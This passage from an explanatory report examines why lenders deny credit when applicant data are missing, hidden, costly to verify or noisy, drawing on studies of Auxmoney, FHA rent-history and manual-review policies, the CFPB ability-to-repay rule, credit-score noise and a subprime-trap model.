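| Ordinary logistic regression, nobody hides anything | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary logistic regression, applicants hide what hurts them | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

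The ordinary model fills each gap with the average or most common value, so anyone whose true value is worse gains by leaving it out. In the Polish and Taiwanese data, this made the model no better than guessing. Truthful logistic regression is at most three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model whose applicants are all honest. MINCUT performs poorly here because there are too many features, but with only four features it performs nearly as well as the other two methods.

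These tests assume that applicants know the model and hide facts only when it helps them. Real applicants know less, so the ordinary model would probably lose less accuracy than the table suggests. The figures are averages over all applicants, so they could mask poor results for people with many gaps in their data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt these people. They argue that this is partly unavoidable, because if anyone could be approved without providing information, everyone could be approved by withholding everything.

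### Sharing bank data in Germany

Nam studied Auxmoney, a lender that let applicants choose whether to share their last four months of bank transactions. The study covers people's first completed applications from January 2018 to May 2022. The proportion who agreed to share rose from 4% in 2018 to about 15% in 2021.

People who looked riskier were more willing to share. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, Nam found that applicants with the worst credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the best. Applicants who didn't own a home were 15% more likely to share than homeowners. This is consistent with the unravelling argument, which compares people who look alike to the lender. Someone with a poor credit score and healthy finances has a lot to gain by sharing. Nam adds that credit scores predict default less precisely for people with poor scores,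 as measured by average squared error. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because squared error also rises when defaults are more common.

To estimate how sharing affected approvals, Nam paired each person who shared, 188,453 in all, with someone who did not. The two people in each pair applied through the same channel in the same year and were close in age, income and credit score. The table's approval rates without sharing are calculated from the percentage increases Nam reports.

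| Credit score | Approval rate without sharing | Change in approval rate with sharing | Change in default rate with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (A–D) | 87% | Up 1.5 points | Down 1.7 points |
| Second (E–G) | 55% | Up 8.5 points | Down 2.3 points |
| Third (H–K) | 26% | Up 11.7 points | Down 2.6 points |
| Worst (L–M) | 14% | Up 3.8 points | No clear difference |

Among applicants who did not share bank data, homeowners were about eight percentage points more likely to be approved than similar applicants who did not own a home, but the difference was less than one point among those who shared it. Applicants who did not own a home could therefore make up for most of that disadvantage by sharing their bank data.

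The lower default rates could mean that safer borrowers chose to share, as the unravelling argument predicts. They could also mean that the bank data helped Auxmoney pick better borrowers from among those who shared, since the lender observed defaults only on loans it had made. Nam tried to distinguish these explanations using Auxmoney's internal score, which exists for rejected applicants too, and found that people who shared had higher scores. But this check is inconclusive because, as Nam points out, the lender might raise a score just because someone shared.

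As more applicants shared their bank data, those who did not became only slightly less likely to be approved. Nam grouped similar applicants and found that when the proportion of a group sharing bank data rose by ten percentage points, the approval rate for the rest fell by 0.1 percentage points. Because so few people shared, lenders could infer little about an applicant from the choice not to. The penalty for not sharing could grow if sharing became the norm.

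Auxmoney also approved 67% of those who did not share, so it kept learning how such people repay. In the running example, the lender denies everyone who does not disclose, so it never learns how they would repay. Making a feature optional leads to censoring only if withholding it is enough to cause a denial, which is more likely when the feature has a large weight or the applicant is weak in other respects.

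### Can an applicant undo the denial?

A homeowner who leaves the question blank in March but answers it in April will get a loan in April. By Chien and colleagues' definition, the lender censors the blank answer, but an applicant can change it. The denial is temporary for owners who learn why they were denied and can prove that they own a home, but it lasts as long as the lender's policy for those who can't prove it.

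When an owner discloses, the lender records the new loan as a loan to an owner, so it learns nothing about people who stay silent. Disclosure also changes the silent group. Once seven of the ten silent owners have disclosed, the remaining 43 silent applicants would repay at a rate of 36.48/43 = 0.848, and denying them as a group is no longer a mistake. The last three owners would still repay with probability 0.96. They are worse off than before, because even an accurate estimate for silent applicants would no longer get them a loan.

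Nam has direct evidence on how often disclosure reverses a denial. On Auxmoney, 6,380 people applied several times on the same day, first without sharing bank data and then with it. Their finances hardly change within a day, so any difference in the outcome probably comes from the data. Sharing it raised their chance of approval by 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on their credit score.

Disclosure still left most denials in place. In the third credit-score group, it raised the approval rate by 9.2 percentage points. If those applicants started with the 26% approval rate of similar people who did not share, disclosure reversed about one in eight of their denials. Many of those still denied may have been poor risks whom the lender was right to reject. The applicants who disclosed knew about the option and were willing to use it, so the result is weak evidence about people who give up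 after one refusal.

### Rent payments in US mortgage applications

In the United States, mortgage applicants who have never owned a home can now use their rent payments to support their applications. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, provides software that checks applications against its standards for the loans it will buy. Since September 2021, the software has been able to look for regular rent payments in an applicant's bank statements if the applicant gives permission (NAHB, *Fannie Mae to Include Rent Payment History as Part of Mortgage Approval*, 2021).

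The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, followed in October 2022. Lin and Perry describe its scoring system in *Updated Analysis on Positive Rental History*. The system accepts a slightly lower overall score from a first-time buyer who has a credit score of at least 620 and can show 12 months of on-time rent payments of at least $300 each. Because a good rent record can only lower the required score, no applicant gains by hiding one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call this property truthful.

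By the end of August 2024, the system had accepted 6,060 loans because of rent history. Their borrowers had average assets of $14,901, compared with $35,543 for all FHA purchase loans in the data. Of these borrowers, 18.6% were Black, compared with 12.4% for all FHA purchase loans. So far, they have been less likely to fall 60 or 90 days behind than borrowers whose scores were just above the ordinary threshold. Lin and Perry caution that the loans are too young for firm conclusions. If the pattern lasts, then the ordinary threshold was excluding people who repay at least as well as some of those who met it.

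Without a rent record, these applications would have gone to a person for manual review rather than being denied. FHA data for the same period include 39,177 purchase loans approved that way, more than six times as many as the 6,060. Manual review takes a lender's time and can end without an approval, but it gives the FHA some repayment records for people its scoring system would not accept. The data cover only completed loans, so they don't show how many applicants without a rent record never got a mortgage.

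Rent history remains uncommon in applications. Only about 10% of the FHA purchase loans had one on record, although 83% went to first-time buyers. Some of those buyers must have lived with family or paid rent in a way they couldn't document. But applicants who disclosed their rent history could benefit only if the lender entered it. Few loans qualified through rent history until March 2023, when the government began requiring lenders to report it. The share of purchase loans accepted for this reason then rose from 0.2% to 0.7% in five months.

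Rent history also helped few applications at Fannie Mae. According to the company's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report* (2026), just over 4,300 benefited in 2025, a year in which it bought 363,659 loans to first-time buyers. More people may have shared their records, because the 4,300 includes only applications that benefited. According to Fannie Mae's *Positive Rent Payment History in Desktop Underwriter* (2025), a record may make no difference, for example because the software had already approved the application, or the software may be unable to evaluate the payments from the bank data it has. Hollier (2025), in *MBA Urges Expanded Use of Rental Payment History*, calls such programs "woefully under-utilized". The Mortgage Bankers Association wants lenders to verify rent digitally and consider it earlier in the process, as MBA Newslink's *MBA's Affordable Homeownership Advisory Council*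 reports.

Renters can also have their rent payments reported to a credit bureau before they apply for any loan. The share of renter households with reported payments rose from 3% to 13% in four years (Hollier, 2025, *A Surge in Rent Reporting, With Mortgages in Mind*). The Urban Institute tested the effect of rent reporting in a randomized trial. According to NLIHC, an affordable housing coalition, the trial recruited renters in 2021 and 2022 and compared those whose rent was being reported with those whose reporting had not yet started. Reports went out only when a tenant had paid or was in good standing with the landlord.

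According to CRE Daily, rent reporting raised scores by 12 points for renters who already had one and made renters more likely to have a score at all. Because renters were assigned to reporting at random, better payers choosing to report cannot explain the gains. Nam's comparison of similar applicants could not rule that out. A 12-point gain would change a lender's decision only for renters already close to its threshold.

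## Facts that are costly to verify

In Chien and colleagues' third home-ownership example, a new law makes it slow and expensive to check whether an applicant owns a home, so lenders generally avoid checking. The lenders trained their models on borrowers whose home ownership they had confirmed. New applicants can still say they own a home, but a lender that doesn't check can't tell whether this is true.

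Unlike the silent owners in the previous example, these owners are willing to disclose the fact, but confirming it is costly for the lender. Whether that cost leads to denial depends largely on how many of the claims are true.

### Check, trust or refuse

In the running example, a loan to an owner earns the lender $220 on average and a loan to a renter loses $20. Suppose that a share q of the applicants who claim to own a home really do, and that checking a claim costs k dollars. If the lender approves every claimant without checking, its expected profit per claimant is

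220q − 20(1 − q) = 240q − 20 dollars.

If it checks every claim and lends only to the true owners, it earns 220q − k. If it denies everyone, it earns nothing.

| Share of claims that are true | Profit per claim if the lender approves without checking | Profit per claim if it checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$8 | $11 − k | Check if k is below $11, otherwise deny everyone |
| 20% | $28 | $44 − k | Check if k is below $16, otherwise approve everyone |
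| 60% | $124 | $132 − k | Check if k is below $8, otherwise approve everyone |

When only 5% of claims are true, the lender must check 20 claims to find one owner. At $11 a check, that costs $220, which is all the profit it expects from the owner's loan. When 60% are true, the lender never denies applicants because checks are expensive, since it does better by trusting everyone and accepting a small loss on the renters.

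More generally, let G be the expected gain on a loan to someone whose claim is true and L the expected loss on a loan to someone whose claim is false. The lender denies everyone when

q < L/(G + L) and k > qG.

Under the first condition, too few claims are true for the lender to profit from trusting them. Under the second, the checks cost more than the lender would earn from the owners they identify. In the running example, L/(G + L) is 20/240, or one in 12. If more than one claim in 12 is true, the lender will not deny everyone, no matter how much a check costs.

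The original 100 applicants could never meet the first condition. If all 60 owners and all 40 renters claimed to own a home, 60% of the claims would still be true. The share of true claims could be 5% only in a very different group of applicants, such as five owners and 95 renters who all claim to own a home.

A lender is more likely to deny everyone if renters are riskier. If renters repaid at a rate of 0.65, a loan to a renter would lose $400, and lending without checking claims of ownership would be profitable only if more than 64.5% of the claims were true. With 60 owners and 40 dishonest renters, the lender would lose an average of $28 per unchecked loan, and it would deny all 100 applicants if each check cost more than $132. If only 33 of the 40 renters lied, the lender would break even without checks. Owners could therefore still get loans when most renters lie, as long as enough of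 the others are honest.

Loan size also matters because a check may cost the same for a small loan as for a large one. If every gain and loss were ten times as large, the lender for whom 5% of claims are true would pay up to $110 for a check instead of $11. A law that made checks cost $50 would then shut out owners who wanted small loans without affecting those who wanted larger ones.

A lender could also ask applicants to pay for the check in advance. Renters would gain nothing by paying for a check they would fail, so most who paid would be owners. Each owner would then cover the price of one check. If the lender paid for everyone's checks instead, it would have to recover the price of 20 from each owner it found. This works only for owners who can afford the fee and think the loan is worth it.

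### Correct beliefs and mistaken ones

A lender that denies everyone because of checking costs may be predicting repayment perfectly. When 5% of claims are true, claimants repay at an average rate of

0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.846,

which is just below the threshold of 0.85. The five owners in every 100 claimants are qualified on the basis of home ownership, but the lender can't tell who they are. Its estimate of 0.846 is right for the group it can identify, just as a Chilean bank could be right about a mixed group after the deletion of default records.

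This kind of denial can end without any new evidence about repayment. If the price of a check fell from $15 to $5, the lender would earn $6 per claim by checking and would start lending to owners at once, because its old records show that owners repay at a rate of 0.96. Those records could be out of date if owners had changed while the lender was turning them away, but the lender would see any fall in the repayment rate from the first new loans.

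The prediction would be wrong if the lender misjudged how many claims were true. If it assumed 5% when the real figure was 60%, claimants would repay at a rate of 0.912, and the lender would forgo $124 on each of them. Software that counted unconfirmed claims as renting, as it can with blank fields, would have the same effect. If a check cost $15, the lender would see no reason to check, so it would never find the owners and correct its assumption.

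This mistake is much easier to uncover than a mistake about repayment, because the lender can check whether someone owns a home without making a loan. Checking 20 claims at random would cost $300 and would turn up about 12 owners where the lender expected one. The lender's old files alone might reveal the mistake. If 60% of applicants owned homes when the lender still checked, and its applicants have not changed, then at least 60% of claims are probably true, even if everyone now claims to own.

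### Self-employed borrowers under the ability-to-repay rule

Income is harder to verify for some people than for others. An employee can show payslips, while a self-employed person may have to document business earnings that change from year to year. Since January 2014, the ability-to-repay rule has given US mortgage lenders a broad legal duty to make a reasonable decision, using verified and documented information, that the borrower can repay. A lender that fails to do this may owe damages, and the borrower can use the failure as a defense against foreclosure.

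A rule that requires lenders to verify claims can cause denials even when most claims are true, because lenders can no longer approve applicants without checking. In the home-ownership example, if 60% of claims were true and checks were expensive, a lender would normally approve everyone. If the law required checks, the lender would deny everyone once a check cost more than $132.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that wrote the rule, studied its effects in the *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019). The report also covers loans made from 2005 to 2007, when lenders relied more on trust. By the end of 2010, 27.1% of those with little or no documentation had at some point been at least 90 days overdue or in foreclosure. House prices collapsed over this period, so false claims about income were not the only reason.

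Lenders can reduce their legal risk by making *qualified mortgages*, which the law presumes to be affordable. In the period the CFPB studied, most loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy counted as qualified. Other loans, except those under separate government programs, generally had to pass a stricter test. The borrower's monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of income, and the lender had to calculate and document debts and income according to detailed instructions called Appendix Q. The rule was therefore most likely to hurt self-employed people whose loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy, most often because the loans were too large.

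#### A two-point fall in approvals

The CFPB obtained records of mortgage applications to nine large lenders from 2013 to 2016. It compared self-employed applicants with similar employees before and after the rule, then compared loans eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac with ineligible loans. The eligible loans served as a control group because the Appendix Q test did not apply to them.

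The rule lowered the approval rate by about two percentage points for self-employed applicants who sought ineligible loans and had debt payments of 43% of income or less. The CFPB concluded that the documentation barriers were "present but not prohibitive".

The estimate is a difference between two changes, and the regression results show how each group contributed.

| Type of loan | How far self-employed approvals lagged behind similar employees' before the rule | After the rule |
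|---|---|---|
| Eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Not eligible | 4.3 points | 5.1 points |

For ineligible loans, the gap between self-employed people and employees grew by only 0.8 points. The other 1.3 points of the roughly two-point estimate come from eligible loans, the control group, where self-employed applicants caught up somewhat. The estimate is right if they would have caught up equally in both groups without the rule. If the improvement was specific to eligible loans, the rule did less harm than estimated.

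The findings are less clear for people with debt payments above 43% of income. The CFPB writes that self-employed applicants in this group fared no worse than others, and one of its regressions supports this, with a difference of 0.3 points. Another regression, on about twice as many applications, shows an extra fall of 4.0 points that is unlikely to be due to chance. The CFPB does not explain why the two results differ.

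#### Who is missing from the records

These figures cover only people who applied. The CFPB points out that applying takes effort and often a fee, so people who expect a refusal may not apply. Self-employed people made up 17% of home-purchase applicants in 2013 and between 16% and 17% in the next three years. This is weak evidence that few of them gave up, because at the average lender in the data about 15% of applications were for ineligible loans. Even a large drop in self-employed applicants for those loans would barely have changed the overall share.

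The CFPB also surveyed lenders in 2018. Of the 87 that described how the rule had changed their business, 31 mentioned more documentation of income, the most common answer. The CFPB separately asked lenders how often they made loans outside the qualified category to borrowers who had not provided the documents that Appendix Q required. Of the 87 lenders that answered this question, 52 said rarely or never, 27 sometimes and eight often.

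The CFPB took this to mean that most borrowers could provide the documents. But the question was about loans that lenders had made, so a lender that turned away everyone without the right documents would also answer "rarely or never".

Outside analysts were more critical than the CFPB. *ATR Rule Limiting Loans to Self-Employed Borrowers* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2019) reports that the Urban Institute's Housing Finance Policy Center believed the rule's standards were keeping some self-employed workers from getting mortgages. This is compatible with the CFPB's estimate of a two-percentage-point fall, which means that two in every 100 such applicants lost an approval they would otherwise have had.

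#### Paperwork and legal risk

The rule had a far greater effect on people whose debt payments were above 43% of income, whether or not they were self-employed. Their approval rate for home purchases with ineligible loans fell by about 21 percentage points. They could document their income perfectly and still fail the test. Lenders could approve them outside the qualified category, but would not get the same legal protection.

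The CFPB found little sign that lenders were screening out people who would not repay. Among denied applicants with high debt, the share with credit scores of 740 or more rose from 34.6% in 2013 to 40.8% in 2014. Among high-debt borrowers who were still approved, the share of loans that fell 60 days behind within two years stayed at 0.6%. The CFPB concluded that lenders were probably trying to avoid lawsuits. Like a high cost of verification, the risk of lawsuits can lead lenders to deny people even when they correctly predict who will repay.

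Lenders gradually became more willing to let high-debt applicants refinance. The approval rate for those seeking ineligible refinance loans fell from 46% to 22% in the first year and recovered to 35% by 2016. The CFPB suggests that lenders accepted these applicants' existing record of mortgage payments as evidence of their ability to repay. For home purchases, the approval rate fell from 53% to 33% and then rose to 39%, but the CFPB attributes that rise to a change in who applied.

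Some high-debt applicants could still get a different loan. The CFPB cites calculations by DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon showing that large loans to borrowers with debt payments above 43% of income fell by 35% after the rule. Of that 35%, 15 percentage points were loans that lenders did not make at all, and 20 were loans to borrowers who ended up below the limit, which they could do by borrowing less.

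Since these studies, the CFPB (2020) has added a category of "seasoned" qualified mortgages, which lets a loan gain qualified status after a period on the lender's books. The two-point and 21-point estimates describe the rule's first three years, so they may not hold today.

### When the FHA dropped a manual review

The FHA, the government mortgage insurer, used to require a person to review every application from a borrower with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. In August 2016, it made this costly review no longer compulsory and began letting software approve these applications directly. In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang studied the effects on lending and repayment.

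They had to estimate how many such loans lenders would have made under the old policy. They looked at how debt levels changed among borrowers the policy did not affect, mainly those with higher credit scores, and assumed that low-score borrowers would have followed the same pattern. By this estimate, the change raised the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3%. The method showed no comparable effect in a year without a policy change.

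The extra loans brought no detectable rise in missed payments among borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. This suggests the human reviews had been keeping out many people who were no riskier than those who got through. The FHA's overall risk still rose slightly because high-debt borrowers with low scores made up more of its lending. Gao and colleagues estimate that this shift raised its average delinquency rate by 1.6% of its previous level.

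Verification costs explain at most part of this, because the FHA stopped requiring extra documents and a human reviewer's judgment at the same time. Lending also grew more where lenders were less busy, which suggests that a shortage of reviewers' time was not the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues think that lenders also worried less about legal trouble when FHA-approved software had made the decision. Lending grew by 16% at banks and 11% at other lenders, which fits this explanation if banks are more cautious about legal risk.

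Lending grew by 11% among White borrowers but only 1% among Black borrowers, and by 14% among high-income borrowers but only 4% among low-income borrowers. In a model that separated lenders' decisions from borrowers' demand, lenders' decisions explained 32% of the racial difference.

### A score that is noisier for some groups

A fact that lenders have about everyone can also be less informative for some people than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in US mortgage applications. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records, information about lenders and marketing data. They used names and addresses to infer which applicants belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, and counted the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

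A rejected applicant has no mortgage to repay, so Blattner and Nelson measured default on other debts. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. Among people who had both a mortgage and other debts, default on one was closely related to default on the other, though the two are not the same.

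They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted default.

| Applicants | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Higher-income | 0.868 |
| Low-income | 0.787 |

The score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants. These differences tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a lender that tested the score only on its own borrowers would underestimate them.

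#### Better formulas did not help

A single formula might work badly for minority applicants because they make up a small part of the data or because their defaults have different causes. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by training their own models on about 365,000 applicants. They gave each group its own model, and in other tests they gave the groups equal weight. Neither change did much to narrow the gap in performance between groups, even when the models used 219 facts from each credit report.

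Much of the gap came from the credit reports themselves. The AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for people with ten to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on record. The score was also less accurate for people with such a default. Differences in the length of credit histories, past defaults and types of loan explained 46% to 53% of the gaps in accuracy.

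The rest of the gap was largest among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often leave out, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, even a much better credit report would not make the score equally accurate for everyone.

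#### How noise turns into rejections

Blattner and Nelson also built a model of a lender's decision. Each applicant has a true level of creditworthiness, and the lender sees two imperfect measures of it. One is the credit score, s₁, and the other, s₂, combines everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's debts, income and down payment. The lender's best estimate is a weighted average,

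(h₀μ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂),

where μ is the average for the applicant's group. The weights h₁ and h₂ are larger when the measures are more precise, and h₀ is larger when people in the group are more alike. The noisier the measures, the more the lender relies on the group average.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an estimate above 0, the group average is −1, and the lender has only the credit score. An applicant's true level and score are both 1. If h₀ is 1 and h₁ is 4, the estimate is (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6, and the lender approves the loan. If the standard deviation of the noise in the score is 2.2 times as large, h₁ falls to 4/2.2², or about 0.83. The estimate drops to about −0.1, and the lender denies the same applicant with the same score.

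The factor of 2.2 is Blattner and Nelson's estimate of how much noisier credit scores are for minority applicants. They based it partly on loans made before regulators' periodic examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage lending in poorer neighborhoods. Banks lend more freely in the months before an examination, so researchers can see how applicants near the approval line repay. If these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the bank must have had useful information about who was risky.

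In the model, if the score were as precise for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of this increase would come from fewer rejections of people a lender would have approved if it had known their true risk. The rest of the gap would remain because the exercise doesn't change differences in underlying default risk or in lenders' other information.

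For low-income applicants, the same improvement would raise approvals by only 0.8 points, about a twentieth of their gap. A more precise score would also identify more people whom lenders should not have approved, which would offset most of the gain. The low-income estimates are also less reliable because the examinations had a weaker measured effect on lending to this group.

These results come from simulations that assume lenders know how noisy the score is for each group and allow for it correctly, so the simulated rejections do not come from mistaken beliefs about a group's risk. Like the lender that can't afford to check ownership, these lenders make the best decisions they can with the information they have, but they still reject some creditworthy people.

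Noise that the lender doesn't know about can make the predictions wrong. Chien and colleagues give an example in which 70 of 100 people in a group would repay, but the training data record 40% of the repayments as defaults. The lender sees a repayment rate of 0.42, which is below its threshold of 0.5, and denies the group. More precise information about each applicant would not correct this error, because the fault is in the records of who repaid.

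### Noisy facts and unavailable facts

A noisy fact still helps a lender distinguish between applicants. With the noisier score in the example, an applicant with a score of 2 would have an estimate of about 0.36 and get a loan. If the score were unavailable, h₁ would be zero and everyone's estimate would be the group average of −1, so the lender would deny them all.

An unchecked claim can be either kind of fact, depending on how many applicants make it falsely. Suppose renters repay at a rate of 0.65, and 10 of the 40 renters falsely claim to own a home. Together with the 60 owners, they would repay at a rate of 0.916, and the lender would approve all 70. If all 40 renters made the claim, the lender could not use it to tell owners from renters and would deny all 100 applicants, as it would if it had never asked.

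In Blattner and Nelson's data, noise led to more rejections but not to the complete denial that Chien and colleagues call censoring. Lenders still approved about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than 50% of others, so they kept learning how many minority borrowers repaid. A fact that is too expensive to check is more likely to lead to complete denial and stop this learning, because the lender has no way to pick out the stronger applicants.

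Blattner and Nelson also simulated unavailable facts by removing everything the lender knew except the credit score. This widened the gap in mistaken rejections between disadvantaged applicants and others. Lenders had been using facts such as income and debts to compensate for disadvantaged applicants' noisier scores, so if verifying those facts became too expensive, minority and low-income applicants would lose the most. This is consistent with the growth in lending after the FHA dropped its manual reviews, because the FHA's software still used applicants' debts and incomes.

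A noisy credit score could also prolong its own effects. People who can't get loans have little chance to build up a credit history, and without one their next application is just as hard to judge. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", after a theory of why high unemployment can outlast its original cause. They did not measure how often it happens.

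## Whether denial lasts in the US credit market

Chien and colleagues define censoring by the decisions of a single lending system. That system may reject renters forever while another lender approves them. Whether people remain unable to get credit depends on which other lenders they can try and whether those lenders have the same mistaken information.

### The subprime trap

*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a market with a mainstream bank that charges low interest rates and a subprime bank that charges high ones. Both banks know that the average profit on a loan is the same for majority and minority borrowers, but the mainstream bank overestimates how much profits vary on loans to the minority group. Because it has to limit its risk of a large loss, it lends only to the majority. The minority group borrows from the subprime bank,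 which doesn't share its repayment records, so the mainstream bank never corrects its mistake.

The bank's rule is easiest to see for a single loan. Suppose the profit follows a normal distribution with an average of μ, and the bank believes that its standard deviation is σ. The bank will accept at most a 5% chance that the profit falls below some negative number ρ. A normally distributed profit falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time, so the bank lends only if

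μ − 1.645σ ≥ ρ, or σ ≤ (μ − ρ) / 1.645.

With an average profit of $2,000 and a loss limit of $8,000, the ceiling on σ is $10,000/1.645, or about $6,080. A bank that believes σ is $7,000 sees a 7.7% chance of losing more than $8,000, so it refuses to lend. If σ is really $5,000, the chance is 2.3%, and the bank would lend if it knew. But it makes no loans to the group, so its belief stays at $7,000.

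This differs from the mistakes in the home-ownership example, where the lender misjudged how likely people were to repay. A loan in that example had only two possible results, so a lender that knew the average profit could work out the standard deviation. Bouyamourn and Tolbert's bank can be right about the average and wrong about the standard deviation because the sizes of its gains and losses vary. It is also a strong assumption that a bank would know a group's average profit without ever having lent to it.

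The subprime bank's willingness to lend also needs explaining. Bouyamourn and Tolbert's formula adds the bank's higher interest to its average profit, and an average of about $3,500 would be enough to satisfy the 5% rule at a σ of $7,000. But the 2026 version of their paper defines the subprime bank's profits so that the higher rate increases its gains and leaves its losses unchanged. By that definition, a loan is equally likely to lose more than $8,000 at either bank, so the subprime bank should refuse too. It would lend if it tolerated larger losses, or if it collected enough interest before a default to make the loss smaller.

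The trap also weakens when a bank makes many loans at once. On 25 loans with independent profits, the average total profit is $50,000, and the bank believes the standard deviation is 7,000 × √25 = $35,000. Under that belief, the total falls below 50,000 − 1.645 × 35,000 = −$7,575 only 5% of the time, which is within the $8,000 limit, so the bank would lend to the group despite its mistaken belief. The model leaves out this effect because it gives each group a single profit figure per period, as if all its members did well or badly together. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, but not to that extent.

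Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite a study by Bayer, Ferreira and Ross, which found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders, even when they had relatively clean credit records. The trap would produce this pattern, but so could discrimination, marketing or the location of branches, none of which requires a bank to misjudge how much profits vary.

### Paying the bank to find out

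Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy that is just large enough to bring the bank within its loss limit. For a single loan, the payment is

ρ − μ + 1.645σ = −8,000 − 2,000 + 11,515 = $1,515.

The bank then lends, sees the result and updates its belief. The payment shrinks as σ falls toward $5,000 and stops once σ is below $6,080. From then on the bank lends without the payment, and the subprime bank has to match its rate to keep any customers.

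The 2025 version of the paper calls this subsidy small, but the proof shows only that it ends after a finite number of loans. How many loans it takes depends on how firmly the bank holds its original belief. In the 2025 version, the bank's estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) after M loans is

(σ₀² + S) / (M + 1),

where σ₀ is the original belief and S is the sum of the squared differences between each loan's profit and the average. The original belief therefore counts for no more than one loan. If the bank measures the differences from the known average of $2,000, there is about a two in three chance that the first loan alone will bring its estimate below the ceiling.

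The formula as printed makes learning even faster, because it measures how each loan's profit differs from the average profit of the loans made so far. After one loan, that average is the loan's own profit, so the difference is zero. The bank's estimate of σ therefore drops from $7,000 to $4,950 even if the first borrower defaults.

A real bank might base its belief on hundreds or thousands of past loans. In the table, the original belief has more weight, and the new loans are assumed to vary as much as the true σ of $5,000 implies.

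| Weight of the original belief, in loans | Subsidized loans before the bank lends without help | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About $1,500 |
| 100 | 101 | About $61,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,007 | About $606,000 |

A guarantee would be much cheaper than an outright payment. Bouyamourn and Tolbert show that any arrangement works if it keeps the bank within its limit while it learns. For example, a government could cover up to $1,515 of any loss beyond $8,000. Losses that large actually occur on only 2.3% of loans, so even the longest case in the table would cost less than $14,000 on average. That case would still take 1,007 loans, and the bank in the model makes one loan to the group per period. If the bank made 25 independent loans at a time, it would learn faster, but it would not need the subsidy.

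In the 2026 version, each past credit file adds one loan's worth of weight to the bank's belief. If the files are accurate, they also bring the belief closer to the truth. A bank with few files can then be badly wrong, but its belief will change quickly. A small subsidy could therefore plausibly correct a mistake that comes from a lack of data. This is less plausible when the bank has thousands of misleading records, such as loans from an exceptionally bad year.

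The United States already has programs that resemble such a guarantee. Bouyamourn and Tolbert mention the FHA's mortgage insurance and suggest redesigning programs like it to cover extreme losses for a limited learning period.

### Missing data in mortgage applications

The 2026 version adds an analysis of 431,551 US mortgage applications from 2024. Each was for a conventional loan (one outside government programs such as the FHA's) to buy a home, and had a single applicant recorded as Black or White. Bouyamourn and Tolbert compared how often lenders' reports lacked an applicant's income or debt-to-income ratio, how often lenders denied the application, and how far interest rates on approved loans exceeded a benchmark for the best borrowers.

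| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications | 19,263 | 412,288 |
| Income missing | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Debt-to-income ratio missing | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Denial rate with complete data | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Denial rate with income missing | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| Interest above the benchmark, complete data | 0.85 points | 0.62 points |
| Interest above the benchmark, income missing | 1.12 points | 0.74 points |

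Applicants with no recorded income are denied more often in both groups, with a difference of 31.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 13.3 for the other group. But missing incomes are too rare to explain much of the overall gap in denial rates between the groups. Only about 440 of the Black applicants had no recorded income. The gap is 16.3 points among applicants with complete data and about 17 when those with missing incomes are included.

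The analysis doesn't test the trap directly, because a missing income is not the same as a short credit history, and the data don't show how variable any bank expected repayments to be. The missing entry may not have influenced the decision. A lender that rejects someone early because of a past bankruptcy may never record the applicant's income, in which case the denial caused the gap in the data. Lenders also differ in how they keep records. García and Garriga (2026) found in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* that missing debt-to-income ratios were concentrated among smaller lenders.

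The analysis also can't show that any denial was a mistake, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, and the public data don't include credit scores. García and Garriga used the same public source to study more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for applicants' recorded finances and for differences between lenders, they found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely than White applicants to be denied.

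The unexplained gap is much smaller when the data include credit scores. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential data on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Black applicants' denial rate was about nine percentage points higher than White applicants', and their average credit score was more than 40 points lower. Adjusting for credit scores, debts, down payments and other facts cut the gap in denial rates to two percentage points. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects facts missing from the data, such as savings. The two studies cover different years and types of loan, so credit scores may not explain all of the difference between their results.

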